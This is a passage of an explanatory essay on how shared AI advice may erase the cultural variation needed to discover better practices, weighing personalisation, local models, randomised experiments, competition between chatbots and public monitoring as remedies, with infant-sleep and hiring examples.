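Varied answers help cultural selection only if people try them, stick with them long enough to see results, and compare those results. Suppose that every evening a chatbot picks a bedtime of 7:00 or 8:00 at random for each family, and all families follow it. On any one evening, about half the children go to bed an hour later than the rest. But over a year, nearly every child has about as many early nights as late ones, so the families' average bedtimes have a standard deviation of only 1.6 minutes. Nobody could tell which bedtime is better by comparing how the children develop.

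If the chatbot instead chose once for each family and repeated that recommendation all year, the standard deviation would be 30 minutes. The answers would be no more varied on any given evening, but the families would have different practices. A model trained with DARLING doesn't do this by itself, because it may recommend Fossil today and Coach tomorrow to the same person. Lasting differences can also result from poor advice. In the simulations described earlier, randomised advice failed when it didn't fit people's other choices.

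### Would personalised models preserve differences?

A chatbot that remembers its users could give lasting advice that differs from person to person. Thejaswi and colleagues modelled this for writing. Each writer has a preferred style and a personal model, which learns partly from that writer's texts and partly from everyone's. If all writers give the AI's style the same weight *λ*, the differences between them settle at:

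share of original differences left = (1 − *λ*) ÷ (1 − *ρλ*)

Here *ρ* is the degree of personalisation, not error correlation. It is 0 if each model learns only from the whole population and 1 if it learns only from its own user. If *λ* is 0.8, 20% of the original differences remain without personalisation, 43% when *ρ* is two-thirds, and all of them with full personalisation. In simulations of 100 writers who varied in how much they conformed, full personalisation raised a diversity index from about 0.057 to 0.171.

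Retraining a single shared model on everyone's writing moves the common style towards what users prefer, but leaves the writers' styles just as similar to each other if they all conform to the model equally.

Personalisation of this kind preserves existing differences without adding new ones. For infant sleep, it would recommend what each family already did, whether or not that was safe. The model also needs settled habits to learn from, which first-time parents don't have. The personalised advisers in the earlier simulations instead looked for improvements that suited each user's other choices.

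### Would more models, or local ones, help?

Adding more AI companies may not widen the range of advice much. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of the models' answers.

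The models could produce the missing views when asked for variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, the set included at least one traditional answer 60% of the time on average, up from 15% when they sampled four ordinary answers. Examples produced this way by a single model were also better for teaching models a range of values than examples from 21 models. A new company is therefore unlikely to add much variety if its model has the same defaults as the others. The errors that the leading models share, described earlier, are another reason to doubt that it would.

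Local models could differ more if they learn from local material. When Zhang and colleagues used Hindi, some existing models moved towards traditional values and an emphasis on security. An earlier study of algorithms that make decisions about people, summarised in elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while building on the same base model had mixed effects. This suggests that training a Vietnamese parenting model on data about Vietnamese families matters more than having a separate Vietnamese company build it.

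Such data may be hard to find, because many local practices leave little written trace. A specialised medical model might also learn from the same guidelines as every other medical model. That is desirable when the guidelines are right, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in them. It is still unclear whether local models differ where it matters. Researchers could find out by comparing what local and global models recommend with what people in each place do. Local models would also need local users, because group boundaries in the earlier simulations preserved variation only when those boundaries were strong.

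### What could deliberate experiments discover?

An AI company could vary its advice on purpose and measure the results. Suppose experts disagree about whether one-year-olds should go to bed at 7:00 or 8:00. The company could ask families to take part, randomly assign each one a bedtime, and keep recommending that bedtime even after replacing the model. A year later, it could ask all the families how their children slept.

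Large companies have enough users to detect small effects, but an experiment that gives groups of families different advice would need many of those users, because some families wouldn't follow the advice and others would have done the same thing without it. If the advice changes the behavior of only one family in ten, the difference between the groups is a tenth of what it would be if every family complied, and the experiment needs about 100 times as many people. It would then need about 780,000 babies in each group instead of 7,800.

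Some methods reduce the cost to participants by shifting them towards better options as results arrive. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the *upper confidence bound* algorithm, which gives a bonus to options that few people have tried. A standard version is:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of trials of all options and *n* is the number of trials of this one. Suppose one way of settling a baby has worked for 60% of 900 families and another for 50% of 20 families. Their scores are 0.72 and 1.33, so the algorithm recommends the second to the next family. An adviser that used averages alone would keep recommending the first. But the algorithm needs the result of each trial to advise the next person, so it suits methods that work or fail within days better than choices such as a retirement plan, whose results take much longer to appear.

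Hedden and Raghavan note that people could in principle leave platforms that experiment on them, but that this pressure doesn't seem strong enough to stop the experiments. People may be less tolerant of an experiment that concerns their child than of one that concerns a list of films.

A company would also test far fewer practices than local traditions have tried. Families in the sleep survey differed in bedtimes, naps, bed-sharing and much else, and a company that tested five routines would learn nothing about the rest. It could also miss good combinations. In the earlier example, a company that tested only bedtimes would advise a family with a late bedtime and a long nap to keep its late bedtime, although changing both would be better. Testing both choices together requires four groups, and testing every combination of 20 two-option choices would require more than a million.

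An AI company that experimented with different advice would presumably test only advice it considered reasonable. In the 1970s, that standard might have excluded putting babies to sleep on their backs, which parents in Hong Kong did. Experiments are good at choosing among plausible options, but independent traditions can preserve an option that experts have wrongly rejected.

Consent is another problem. In 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week to study the effect on their emotions, without asking their permission for the study. Many people objected when researchers published the results in 2014. Families in an experiment on bedtime should know that they are taking part and that nobody is sure which advice is better. Some would then try the other group's bedtime, which would weaken the comparison, but getting consent is more important.

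Privacy becomes harder to protect when results take years to appear, because researchers would have to link conversations with a chatbot to medical or financial records. The company running the experiments could also decide which practices to test, avoid those that might hurt its business, and keep unwelcome results secret. Independent ethical review and a public register of experiments would reduce these risks. A university or health service could also hold the data, but it would still depend on the company to deliver the advice as agreed.

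### Could models compete in place of traditions?

AI companies already compete for users, so better advice might spread as people move to better models. That requires models to gain users because their advice leads to better results. In the Price equation, selection is zero if how many users models gain is unrelated to those results, even when the models differ widely.

Competition among chatbots probably does little to improve advice whose results take a long time to appear, such as how to save for retirement. ChatGPT lost much of its share of American prompts in the first half of 2026, long before anyone could know how its users' retirements would turn out. People may have switched because another chatbot was cheaper, already on their phone or better at writing code. Competition should improve recipes and computer programs more, because users soon find out whether they work.

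Competition between versions has a similar weakness. When a company replaces a model for all its users at once, the old and new versions don't advise similar people over the same period. The company could allow a fair comparison by keeping the old version for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, but those users would miss any improvements.

Competition between traditions didn't reliably eliminate harmful practices either, since putting babies to sleep on their fronts spread despite the danger. But different traditions lasted for decades, long enough for researchers to compare their results. A few models that make the same mistakes and change every few months would leave researchers much less to compare.

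### What could public institutions do?

Public institutions could preserve groups that don't use AI. People who avoid AI by choice may differ from the rest in other ways, so introducing a new service in stages would give a fairer comparison. A health service that planned to offer all new parents an AI adviser could begin in randomly chosen districts and add the rest over several years. Parents in the later districts could still ask ChatGPT, so this would measure the effect of the new service, not of AI advice in general. A few years would also be too short to measure outcomes that take decades to appear.

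Recording advice and outcomes would be cheaper. Nurses could ask parents at routine child health checks what chatbot advice, if any, they had followed. AI companies could publish each model version's answers to a standard list of questions. If a health problem appeared years later, researchers could look up what chatbots had recommended at the time, as they did with old British parenting books.

In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues could find people whom algorithms had rejected for every job only because one vendor had tracked applicants across employers. Large American employers report on their staff to the discrimination regulator every year, but those reports contain anonymous totals, so researchers can't use them to follow a person from one employer to another.

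Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies monitor how much employers rely on the same algorithms. Market shares alone would be misleading, because one company's models can reject different people while models from different companies reject the same ones. The team also wants legislators to consider guaranteeing independent researchers access to data, as the European Union does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. The team worries that its findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

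Current rules seldom address this kind of concentration. New York City requires yearly audits of whether a hiring tool treats demographic groups differently, but elmerdata points out that these audits don't cover how many employers use the same tool. Enforcement is also weak. In a survey of 32 companies, the city found one compliance problem where state auditors found at least 17. Financial authorities have paid more attention to shared models. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that traders who rely on a few models could make similar bets.

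For everyday advice, an agency could ask the main chatbots the same practical questions every few months, record what they recommend, and survey what people do. Agreement between chatbots wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. But if most people were adopting an untested practice, the agency could pay for a trial while enough people were still doing something else.
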